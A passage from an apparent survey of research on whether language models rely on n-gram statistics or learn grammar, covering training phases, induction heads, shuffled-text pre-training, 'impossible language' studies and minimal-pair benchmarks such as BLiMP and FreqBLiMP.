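Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoid choosing a new rule for each context. They fit a single formula to all of a model's predictions:

log P_model(w) ≈ a + b₁ × log P₁(w) + b₂ × log P₅(w) + b₃ × similarity(w, context)

P₁ is the word's unigram frequency and P₅ is its 5-gram probability, which backs off to shorter sequences when the longer one has no counts. The similarity term compares the word's vector with the average vector of the words in its context. A separate program learns these vectors from which words occur together, so the term roughly measures co-occurrence at a distance. A regression on about 78,000 words sets a, b₁, b₂ and b₃, which are then the same for every word.

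The study repeats this for 1,418 model instances, each a model at one point in its training. The models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and include transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to all the earlier words. The test words come from web sentences outside the models' training data.

The formula explains the most variance in each model's log-probabilities early in training, when word frequency has its greatest influence. At that point it explains between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The Pythia transformers, which train for 143,000 steps, reach this peak within roughly the first 1% of training. The share explained then drops sharply. It levels off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and drops most in the largest ones, though even there it never falls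 below 50%.

So the 98% figure is for a model that has learned little more than which words are common. For large, fully trained models, the three predictors still explain at least half of the variance, which is a lot for a formula with four numbers. Michaelov and colleagues note that the largest models start to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the same period in which the formula starts to explain less of their variance. The largest models may have begun to use cues the formula leaves out, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish this.

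### From single words to longer sequences

The early peak is part of a regular sequence. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2-style models from scratch and saved more than 200 checkpoints of each. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, they repeated common phrases, and 86.5% of their continuations contained "of the first". By 10,000 steps, they could continue "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life."

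Chang and colleagues compared the models' surprisals with those of n-gram models throughout training. The models matched unigram frequencies most closely around step 1,000, then bigrams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams in turn. Nguyen's transformers continued this pattern, eventually moving away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context while still getting closer to rules with six or seven.

Bigram and unigram probabilities resemble each other, so a model that learns word frequencies will automatically look more like a bigram model. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), an earlier study of the same effect, found that this mostly explains why the models first move toward bigram probabilities. But the models kept getting closer to bigram probabilities after they had begun to move away from unigram ones, which the resemblance can't explain.

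Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this more directly by giving Pythia models artificial text generated by unigram and bigram models. This text matches real text only in its word or word-pair frequencies. The Pythia models' loss on it fell early in training, then rose as they came to rely on regularities that the artificial text lacks. Late in training the loss fell again, to below its earlier minimum, because the models had learned to infer an unfamiliar text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

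Belrose and colleagues suggest an explanation for why transformers learn shorter n-grams first, based on writing the loss as a series. The first terms depend on how often single tokens occur, the next on pairs, and so on. The later terms should be very small at the start of training, so gradient descent can exploit short n-grams first. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) adds a reason why the learning happens in separate stages. In a simplified setting, a transformer that has learned a shorter n-gram than it needs is at a point where the gradient is almost zero, so its training can stall there for a while.

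Neither the effect nor the two arguments are specific to attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 on, the predictions of any two models correlated at 0.93 or more. They conclude that the sequence probably comes from the task of predicting the next word. Even late in training, the models keep a trace of the n-gram phase, giving common words a higher probability than 5-gram counts justify. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that these n-gram-like predictions best match how long people take to read.

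### N-gram machinery inside the network

Evidence from inside trained transformers shows that some of their parts do work like an n-gram table.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines the small networks that follow attention in each layer of Meta's OPT models. Some neurons in the lower half of the layers are active only for particular tokens, whatever comes before them. One responds to "weather" in its various spellings, raising the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowering the score of "weather" itself. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 such token detectors, and smaller models have fewer. Within the OPT family, larger models also have more neurons that detect bigrams and trigrams.

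In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a complete bigram model inside a transformer. They froze the trained weights and searched for a subset that would reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights, except the token vectors, were set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, regardless of the size of the full model. In the largest Pythia model they tested, with a billion parameters, the best subset's surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.987, compared with 0.632 for the whole model. The transformer thus still contained a bigram model long after its own predictions had diverged from bigram predictions. Most of the bigram model's weights were in the first layer.

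This kind of search has the same weakness as a powerful probe, since it might assemble a bigram model from weights that never served as one. Chang and Bergen found fairly good bigram subsets even in networks with random weights. Deletion gives better evidence. When they deleted a subset with only 0.17% of the billion-parameter model's weights, the loss rose steeply, while deleting a random subset of the same size made almost no difference. With their bigram subsets deleted, models generated one common token over and over. The model therefore uses these weights, though the test doesn't show whether it uses them only for bigrams.

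Some heads use n-gram statistics from the prompt instead of the training data. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". In the simplest version, a head in an earlier layer labels each token with the one before it. The induction head then finds the token labelled "cat", which is "sat", and copies it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads produce much of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt. They work on sequences that never occurred in training, so no rule based on training counts can predict their output.

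*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the importance of these heads by switching them off. On artificial token sequences with a pattern to learn, the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to do part of the task.

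Induction heads appear after the model has learned ordinary bigrams. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed this by training a small transformer on sequences where some token pairs had fixed probabilities and others had probabilities that were new in each sequence. The model learned the fixed pairs quickly and developed an induction head more slowly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive that in a similarly simplified model the delay grows with the square of the context length. Induction heads could explain the late improvement that Belrose and colleagues saw on artificial text.

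*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports attention heads that match several preceding tokens. Building such "n-gram heads" into models with 340 million parameters lowered perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. Counting sequences in the prompt evidently helps predict such text, and the models had not fully learned to do it by themselves.

### Easy to represent, hard to learn

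Svete and Cotterell proved that transformers can represent any n-gram model, but not that training will find one. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and compared small transformers with count-based methods. Some of the n-gram models were arbitrary, meaning that the probabilities after one sequence were unrelated to those after any other. In others, similar sequences led to similar probabilities because they shared parameters.

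The numbers below are divergences from the true probabilities, so lower is better. The alphabet is the number of different symbols.

| n-gram model to learn | Counting | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary, n = 6, alphabet of 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary, n = 6, alphabet of 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| Shared parameters, n = 6, alphabet of 16 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Shared parameters, n = 12, alphabet of 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 |

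An arbitrary model is a pure lookup table, and the transformers learned it badly even when counting did well. They did much better when they could generalise from one sequence to similar ones, and there they clearly outperformed counting on long sequences over a large alphabet. Natural language is closer to the case that allows generalisation, because similar words follow "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". A transformer's agreement with n-gram counts on ordinary text is therefore unlikely to come from memorising a table entry by entry. However, the experiment used small models and little training data, and a large model could have enough capacity to memorise such a table even if transformers are poor at learning one.

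### What a high percentage leaves room for

Even if three simple predictors explained 99% of the variance in a fully trained model's log-probabilities, grammar could still account for more than 1% of what the model does, as a small calculation shows.

If the log-probabilities of words in a text have a standard deviation of 4 bits, their variance is 16. A transformer could follow the simple formula exactly except at one word in a hundred, where it uses the grammatical subject to raise the correct verb's probability from 0.05 to 0.8, a change of 4 bits. These words would add 0.01 × 4² = 0.16 to the unexplained variance, or 1% of the total. The share of variance explained would therefore be only one percentage point lower for a model that tracks subjects perfectly than for one that never does, although the two would disagree about nearly every sentence like "the keys to the old cabinet are here".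 Their average surprisal would differ by only 0.04 bits per word.

Some of the variance that the predictors explain also reflects grammar. Bigram counts partly reflect subject-verb agreement, so the regression attributes variance to them even where the model's prediction depended on the subject.

By the same logic, the unexplained half in the largest models isn't a measure of grammar. Some of it may come from sequences longer than five words, from repetition within the text, or from similarities of meaning that fixed word vectors miss. The result also depends on which words were tested. Michaelov and colleagues used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This excludes most sentences with names in them, and therefore many cases where a prediction depends on knowing a fact.

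How closely a model follows its training counts also depends on the task. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted how often phrases from a question and its answer occurred in the same training document, and compared these counts with the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answers. The counts and probabilities correlated clearly for general-knowledge questions, and for some versions of the count the correlation grew with model size. There was no significant correlation for translation or grade-school mathematics, though the mathematics result is hard to interpret because the models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the training data, which is better evidence that they were not just repeating frequent combinations.

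Average results on ordinary words can't show whether a model has learned grammar, so researchers also test it on words too rare for n-gram counts to help, or change its training text.

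## Models pre-trained on shuffled and artificial text

If a transformer's ability comes mainly from learning which words occur together, pre-training it on sentences with the words in random order should do little harm. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure. They pre-trained the 125-million-parameter model from scratch on several altered versions of the same 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each resulting model on unshuffled examples.

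The table shows how the main conditions change one sentence from Wikipedia.

| Condition | What the model trains on |
| --- | --- |
| Natural text | All species of "Datura" are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers. |
| Shuffled 4-grams | flowers. poisonous, species of "Datura" are All especially their seeds and |
| Shuffled words | seeds and species of poisonous, "Datura" their are All flowers. especially |
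| Word frequencies only | Words drawn at random according to how common they are in the whole corpus |
| No positions | The natural sentence, but with no information about where each word stands |

Shuffling the words within each sentence keeps "Datura" in the same sentence as "poisonous" and "seeds", so a model can still learn that these words occur together. Text sampled from word frequencies lacks these associations, except between the words within a name, because the sampling kept names whole.

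### Most of the benefit survives

These are the accuracies after fine-tuning on four of the tasks. The task in QQP is to determine whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and in PAWS, whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. For example, "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" are not paraphrases.

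| Pre-training | QQP | MNLI | RTE | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural text | 91.3 | 86.1 | 73.6 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled 4-grams | 91.4 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled words | 91.0 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 89.7 |
| Word frequencies only | 85.6 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| No positions | 87.8 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| No pre-training | 81.5 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling the words in the pre-training text lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points across the tasks scored by accuracy. Shuffling 4-grams lowered it by 1.3 points, and training on word frequencies alone lowered it by about 18. On MNLI, pre-training on natural text added 20.4 points to the score of an untrained network, and pre-training on shuffled text added 16.9, or 83% of that gain. The loss seemed larger on CoLA, the test of grammatical acceptability, where the score fell from 52 to 31, but results varied so much between runs that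 the size of the drop is uncertain.

The PAWS result is surprising, since a model that ignores word order can't tell whether the dog or the postman is the subject. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models picked up word order during fine-tuning, so they shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well. Accuracy on QQP barely changed, so that task hardly needs word order. Accuracy on PAWS, RTE and CoLA depended a good deal on whether the fine-tuning examples were in natural order. The models pre-trained on shuffled text had evidently learned to use word order from the naturally ordered examples.

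### Trained probes and direct tests disagree

Sinha and colleagues also tested the models' grammar without fine-tuning them. In the next table, the first column of figures shows the percentage of words for which a trained probe found the word they depend on. The other two columns show results from direct tests, which a model passes if it gives the correct form of a masked word a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. One test uses Wikipedia sentences with at least one agreement attractor, and the other uses constructed minimal pairs.

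| Pre-training | Parse probe | Wikipedia sentences | Minimal pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural text | 80.4 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Shuffled 4-grams | 78.0 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Shuffled words | 69.3 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Word frequencies only | 74.2 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

The probe finds almost as much structure in the model trained on shuffled 4-grams as in the one trained on natural text, but on the Wikipedia sentences the shuffled 4-gram model scores 24 points lower. The probe also does better on the frequency-only model, which could not have learned how words combine, than on the shuffled-word model. Much of the probe's success must therefore come from the 12,543 parsed sentences used to train it. Other probes gave mixed results. With shuffled-word training, the score for identifying whether the object is singular or plural rose from 75.9 to 83.4, but the score for detecting whether two neighbouring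 words had been swapped fell from 81.8 to 58.4, not far above chance.

The shuffled-word model does badly on agreement because shuffling removes the word order that shows which noun a verb goes with. Once shuffled, "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The cabinet to the keys is old" differ only in their verbs. Some of the drop may also come from the model never having seen an ordered sentence before the test. A third direct test, on grammatical nonsense sentences, showed no clear gap, but even the natural model scored only 69% on it, and results varied widely between runs.

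Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked pre-training succeeds mostly because models learn higher-order co-occurrence statistics, meaning which sets of words, not just pairs, tend to appear in the same sentence.

### Shuffled text still contains some word order

One of their own results doesn't fit this explanation well. The model without positions was trained on natural text, which has the same co-occurrences, yet it scored 19 points lower on MNLI than the shuffled-word model. This suggests that shuffling left some information about word order, since the positions of words in shuffled text should otherwise have been useless.

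Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that information about order survives shuffling in several ways. The main one is tokenization. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If the tokenizer splits "moonflowers" into "moon" and "flowers", those tokens stay next to each other and in the right order after any shuffle. The model can learn from such cases that neighbouring positions are related.

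Some original word pairs also survive by chance. In a random shuffle of n words, each pair of neighbours has a 1 in n chance of staying together in the same order, so short sentences tend to keep a larger share of their pairs. The shuffled Datura sentence still contains "species of" and "seeds and", two of its ten original pairs. Finally, sentence length is informative because some words, such as "thank", are typical of short sentences. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a small model on random words, drawing from one set of frequencies for short sentences and another for long ones. Its position vectors developed a regular pattern, which did not appear when all sentences used the same frequencies.

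They then trained a classifier to tell from two words' representations which word comes first in a natural sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the natural model, 72% for the shuffled-word model and 50% for the model without positions. The first two models receive every word's position as input, so the classifier's accuracy may show only that they preserve this information, not that they know anything about English word order.

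A better argument is that adding position vectors to the position-free model just before fine-tuning didn't improve scores except on MNLI, where adding random noise also helped. Fine-tuning data alone was evidently not enough to teach a network to use positions, so the shuffled-word model must have learned to use them in pre-training, from whatever order the shuffling had left.

### What follows for models and for benchmarks

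Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the models on harder tasks. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", co-occurrence doesn't help decide who "he" is, because both names fit the other words equally well. The answer depends on who did the explaining. On WinoGrande, a large collection of such problems whose designers filtered out statistical shortcuts, the natural model scored 62.9% and the shuffled-word model 55.7%. Since guessing scores 50%, shuffling removed more than half of the model's lead over chance. On a reading-comprehension task with similar filtering, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1.

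The small losses on the earlier tasks thus mostly reflect what those tasks require. A model can score well on them with little knowledge of word order, though a model trained on natural text may reach its score differently. Models within 4 points of each other on MNLI differed by 32 points on agreement in the direct tests. Co-occurrence is enough for most of the gain on these benchmarks, but pre-training on natural text also teaches the model some grammar that the benchmarks hardly measure.

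### Next-token models and "impossible" languages

The 2021 and 2022 studies are now mostly of historical interest because they tested small masked models that could still learn word order during fine-tuning. Later experiments train next-token models and measure how well they predict the altered text itself.

Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn real languages no more easily than ones no human could acquire, and so we can learn nothing about human language from them. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffle the words of each sentence, either at random, by a fixed rule that depends on the sentence's length, or within small windows. Others reverse all or part of the sentence. The subtlest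 versions replace the verb's ending with a marker placed four words after the verb, so that "They clean his very messy bookshelf" becomes "They clean his very messy bookshelf P", where P stands for plural.

English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by shuffles that depend on length, then shuffles within windows, where smaller windows were easier. Reversed text came close to its English control, and the displaced markers made very little difference to overall perplexity. But Kallini and colleagues found that the model predicted the markers themselves best when they came directly after the verb.

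A random shuffle would be harder for any learner. Ten different tokens can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so even a model given the ten tokens in advance would need 21.8 bits to predict their order, a perplexity of about 4.5. A shuffle that depends only on sentence length is reversible, so a perfect predictor would give the shuffled sentence exactly the same total surprisal as the original. Any extra perplexity therefore reflects what is difficult for GPT-2 to learn.

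Kallini and colleagues plausibly attribute the preference for English to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. But an n-gram model would show much the same preference. Its predictions get worse when related words move apart, and reversing a sentence hardly affects them because the same words stay adjacent. So these perplexities are evidence against the claim that language models learn everything equally well, but not evidence that GPT-2 prefers grammatical structure as such.

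### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Experiments in other languages have given conflicting results. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) used translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. Across languages, however, there was no clean boundary between real and altered text, as real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English shuffled in windows of three words.

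In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. This count treats tiny and large differences alike, and one of the alterations only swaps the first and third tokens of a sentence. But most of the learning curves nearly coincided, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Ziv and colleagues used a different tokenizer and training schedule, and they acknowledge that such choices might explain the discrepancy, but argue that a measure of what is learnable shouldn't depend on these choices.

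Perplexity has another weakness as a measure of learnability. When Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases into a fixed order that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting", perplexity was lower than for the real language, probably because real languages allow some variation and a fixed order is more predictable. But when tested directly, models trained on the real language preferred its word order over the altered one more reliably than models trained on the altered orders preferred theirs.

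A commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), argues that models learn many impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are just more complex or random. Random shuffles fit that explanation. So do length-dependent shuffles, which aren't random but are complex, since the model has to learn a separate rearrangement for every sentence length. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much bigger difference between natural and reversed text, with final losses of 0.83 and 1.81. This result needs replication because it comes from only one model per condition, and Kallini and colleagues, who trained five, had found reversal almost harmless.

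All these experiments used small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each figure is the percentage by which an alteration raises perplexity over its English control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
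| Marker four words late | 32.9 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Shuffled by length | 58.3 | 39.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Shuffled at random | 83.9 | 88.2 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, but the Llama and Qwen models they fine-tuned on the altered text had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. A model already trained on English could learn to undo a reversal and then apply the grammar it has learned, which would produce the same small gaps. The experiment therefore shows that large models adapt well to recoded English, but not that they would learn it from scratch.

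The perplexities also look too low. The largest model scores 3.44 on randomly shuffled text, but sentences in this corpus average about ten words, and the lowest possible perplexity for ten different tokens in random order is about 4.5. The averages may include padding or other tokens that are trivial to predict, which would make every gap look smaller.

### Artificial languages with nested dependencies

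Besides shuffling English to remove its structure, researchers have pre-trained models on structured data that contains no English. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found in 2020 that recurrent networks trained on music or computer code were better at predicting human language afterwards than untrained ones. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, designed artificial languages whose "words" are numbers to find out which kinds of structure help. After pre-training, the researchers froze the network, gave it new vectors for English words and trained only those, so any benefit had to come from how the network processes a sequence.

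Pre-training on an artificial language did not help when its words were independent of each other, even if the word frequencies were realistic. It did help when each sentence had a topic that made some words more likely, or when words came in pairs, like opening and closing brackets. Nested pairs helped more than pairs that could cross. In the nested language, a sentence might be "<5 <84 84> 5>", with one pair entirely inside the other, much as a relative clause sits between a subject and its verb. Natural languages still worked best, and Spanish and Japanese prepared the network for English about as well as English did.

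Using probes, Ri and Tsuruoka found that training on the nested language made the network keep more information about neighbouring tokens in each token's representation. What transfers may therefore be partly a general tendency to use context and position, rather than an abstract form of grammar. A network needs to use context and position for n-grams as well as for grammar.

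## Grammatical choices with rare words, and human judgements of sentences

The direct tests of grammar exposed weaknesses in the shuffled-text models that most benchmarks had missed. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the two sentences in a minimal pair. A researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and counts the model as correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. The method needs no labelled training examples, so a good score can't come from a probe that learned the task itself.

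Anything before the point where the two sentences diverge contributes equally to both totals and cancels out. For "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old", the difference in log-probability is

[log P(are | The keys to the cabinet) − log P(is | The keys to the cabinet)] + [log P(old | … are) − log P(old | … is)]

Only the first bracket tests agreement, and the second can hide a mistake. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give the example of "The cats are numerous". Because "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is", a model could give this sentence a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" even if it had predicted "is" after "cats". They compared whole-sentence scores with scores for the critical word alone, and the averages were similar.

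Their Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP) has become the standard test of this kind. It has 67 "paradigms" covering 12 areas of English grammar, each with 1,000 sentence pairs that share the same contrast. A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists, with a vocabulary of just over 3,000 items. When 20 people judged a sample, the majority chose the sentence intended as grammatical in 96.4% of pairs.

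| Accuracy (%) | All paradigms | Subject-verb agreement | Argument structure | Islands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-gram model | 61.2 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 57.2 |
| Recurrent network | 69.8 | 80.1 | 73.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 78.3 | 70.6 |
| Individual people | 88.6 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 84.9 |

Argument structure concerns which subjects and objects a verb can take. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. For example, "which" can't move out of the phrase "which bikes", so "Which is John fixing bikes?" is an ungrammatical version of "Which bikes is John fixing?"

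The 5-gram model scored only 61% on BLiMP despite having counts from 3.1 billion tokens, so counts of short word sequences are not enough to do well on it. GPT-2's lead over the recurrent network may have little to do with its transformer architecture, since it trained on roughly a hundred times as much text. GPT-2's accuracy on agreement fell by 22 points when an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject) stood between the subject and the verb.

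*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Implausibility matters less because it affects both sentences of a pair. A bigger problem is that most of the words are common, so a model might get part of its score from familiar combinations.

### Nonsense sentences and rare nouns

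Testing models on nonsense sentences removes familiar word combinations. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) took sentences with long-distance agreement and replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and a model was right if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find". On the English nonsense, a 5-gram model was right 43% of the time, down from 63% on the original sentences, and a recurrent network was right 74% of the time, down from 81%. In Italian, the network scored 85.5% on nonsense and people scored 88.4%.

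The same network did far better on Linzen and colleagues' sentences than their own word-prediction networks had. Linzen and colleagues had therefore been too pessimistic about word prediction, even for recurrent networks.

Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether transformers handle rare nouns worse than common ones. They put at least 700 nouns into templates such as "The [noun] next to the boys jumps" and measured how strongly GPT-2, BERT and a third transformer favoured the grammatical version. The most common nouns occurred more than 10,000 times as often as the rarest, but frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in these scores. All three models did better on some nouns than others, and largely on the same ones, for reasons that Yu and colleagues could not identify. They also taught BERT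 and GPT-2 an invented noun, "wug", with five example sentences. With some kinds of example, the models then handled agreement for "wug" about as well as for real nouns.

If the models relied on counts of particular nouns with particular verbs, they should have done much worse on rare nouns. But the study covers only nouns and number agreement, and English marks number visibly on most nouns and present-tense verbs.

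### FreqBLiMP

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, extended the test to rare nouns, verbs and adjectives in all 67 BLiMP paradigms. They regenerated the benchmark three times, each time with words from a different frequency band. They left names and function words such as "the" and "who" unchanged. Each band has 67,000 new pairs. The examples below come from a paradigm on passives, where the unacceptable sentence contains a verb that can't take an object.

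| Band | Occurrences per billion words | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 3,200–316,000 | Andrea isn't avoided by Irene. | Andrea isn't responded by Irene. |
| Rare | 250–1,600 | All fitters are lauded by most laymen. | All fitters are toiled by most laymen. |
| Very rare | 16–160 | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman. | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman. |

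White and Arase tested seven base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The letter B stands for billions of parameters.

| Accuracy (%) | Common | Rare | Very rare | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 | −1.4 |
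| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3 | 76.9 | 75.7 | −1.6 |

The probability of the sentences fell much more steeply. The average log-probability per word dropped by 2.58 from the most frequent words to the least frequent. If the logarithms are natural, each word became about 13 times less probable on average.

The two results are compatible because the rare words mostly appear in both sentences of a pair. If rare words lower the totals from −30 and −33 to −50 and −53, the acceptable sentence still scores 3 higher. In the seven models, the average difference changed by no more than 0.24 between the common and very rare bands.

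Replacing the words also removed most of the familiar word combinations. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9% of the pairs from the original BLiMP and 86% of those from the very rare band, yet average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%. So for most of these choices, the models can't be relying much on having seen the content words together.

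Even the "very rare" words may have appeared often in training. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a typical word from the lowest band, at about 70 occurrences per billion, could have appeared around a million times. Some of the missing word pairs may have appeared too. The benchmark tests whether models keep their grammatical preferences when they have less evidence about particular words, not how they handle words they have hardly seen.

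### Where rare words do matter

The average decline is small, but paradigms differ widely. These are the seven models' average scores on four paradigms, with an example of each.

| The choice depends on | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Common (%) | Very rare (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which verbs take an object | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman. | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman. | 80.4 | 65.8 |
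| Gender | Every opa isn't slicing himself. | Every opa isn't slicing itself. | 97.4 | 90.1 |
| Animacy | This shamash exhorts the chartists. | Every epigraph exhorts the chartists. | 70.9 | 63.7 |
| Number agreement | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes. | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafe. | 66.3 | 74.7 |

In the first three rows, the model must have learned a fact about a particular word: that "loll" takes no object, that an opa is a grandfather, or that a shamash (a synagogue attendant) is a person and an epigraph is not. The form of these words doesn't show these facts, so a model can learn them only from the contexts in which the words appear. In the last row, the endings show which words are singular and which are plural, so the model only has to connect the verb with "yokel" and not with "maskers".

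Agreement improved with very rare words. White and Arase attribute this to familiar sequences of common words, which can favour the wrong verb. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong verb would produce the familiar "sergeants have". In the equivalent sentence with very rare words, it would produce "zombis have", which is much less familiar. The typical loss from an attractor in a relative clause fell from 24 points with common words to 17 with very rare ones. This suggests that the models use both local word sequences and something closer to grammatical structure, and that the two can conflict. The remaining 17-point loss shows that the models don't always follow structure, even when the wrong verb forms a much less familiar phrase.

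People have trouble with the same contrasts. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms. In the paradigms where the models did worse with rare words, the speakers could not decide on 16% of pairs with common words and 33% with very rare words, often because they didn't know a word. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 98% to 88%. In the paradigms where the models held steady, the speakers' accuracy stayed near 98%. The models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, so unclear test items explain only part of the decline. Much of the rest looks like a gap in vocabulary rather than grammar, as when someone knows how passives work but has never met the verb "loll".

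### What sentence probability measures

The 6.7-point decline comes from a second scoring method, in which White and Arase asked each model whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On pairs like "Shysters thieve" and "Shysters chasten", but with common words, six of the base models averaged 67% by sentence probability and 87% by questioning. With very rare words, the first figure hardly changed, while the second fell to 73%. The gap between methods is even larger for the assistant version of Gemma 4 31B, which averaged 59% by sentence probability and 88% by questioning across the whole benchmark. Its later training may have made the probability of a sentence outside any conversation a poor guide to what it has learned about grammar.

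Questioning a model can miss grammar that it encodes, because the model may be unable to answer questions about it. The smallest Gemma model scored close to chance when questioned. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the disadvantage of questioning shrinks as models become more capable, and that questioning can slightly outperform sentence probability in large enough models.

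Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a mathematical account of when sentence probability is informative. They treat a sentence s as the result of two hidden factors, the message m that someone wants to express and whether the person expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

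Suppose errors are rare, with probability ε, and both sentences in a minimal pair most likely express the same message. Then, approximately,

log P(acceptable) ≈ log P(m)

log P(unacceptable) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + a constant

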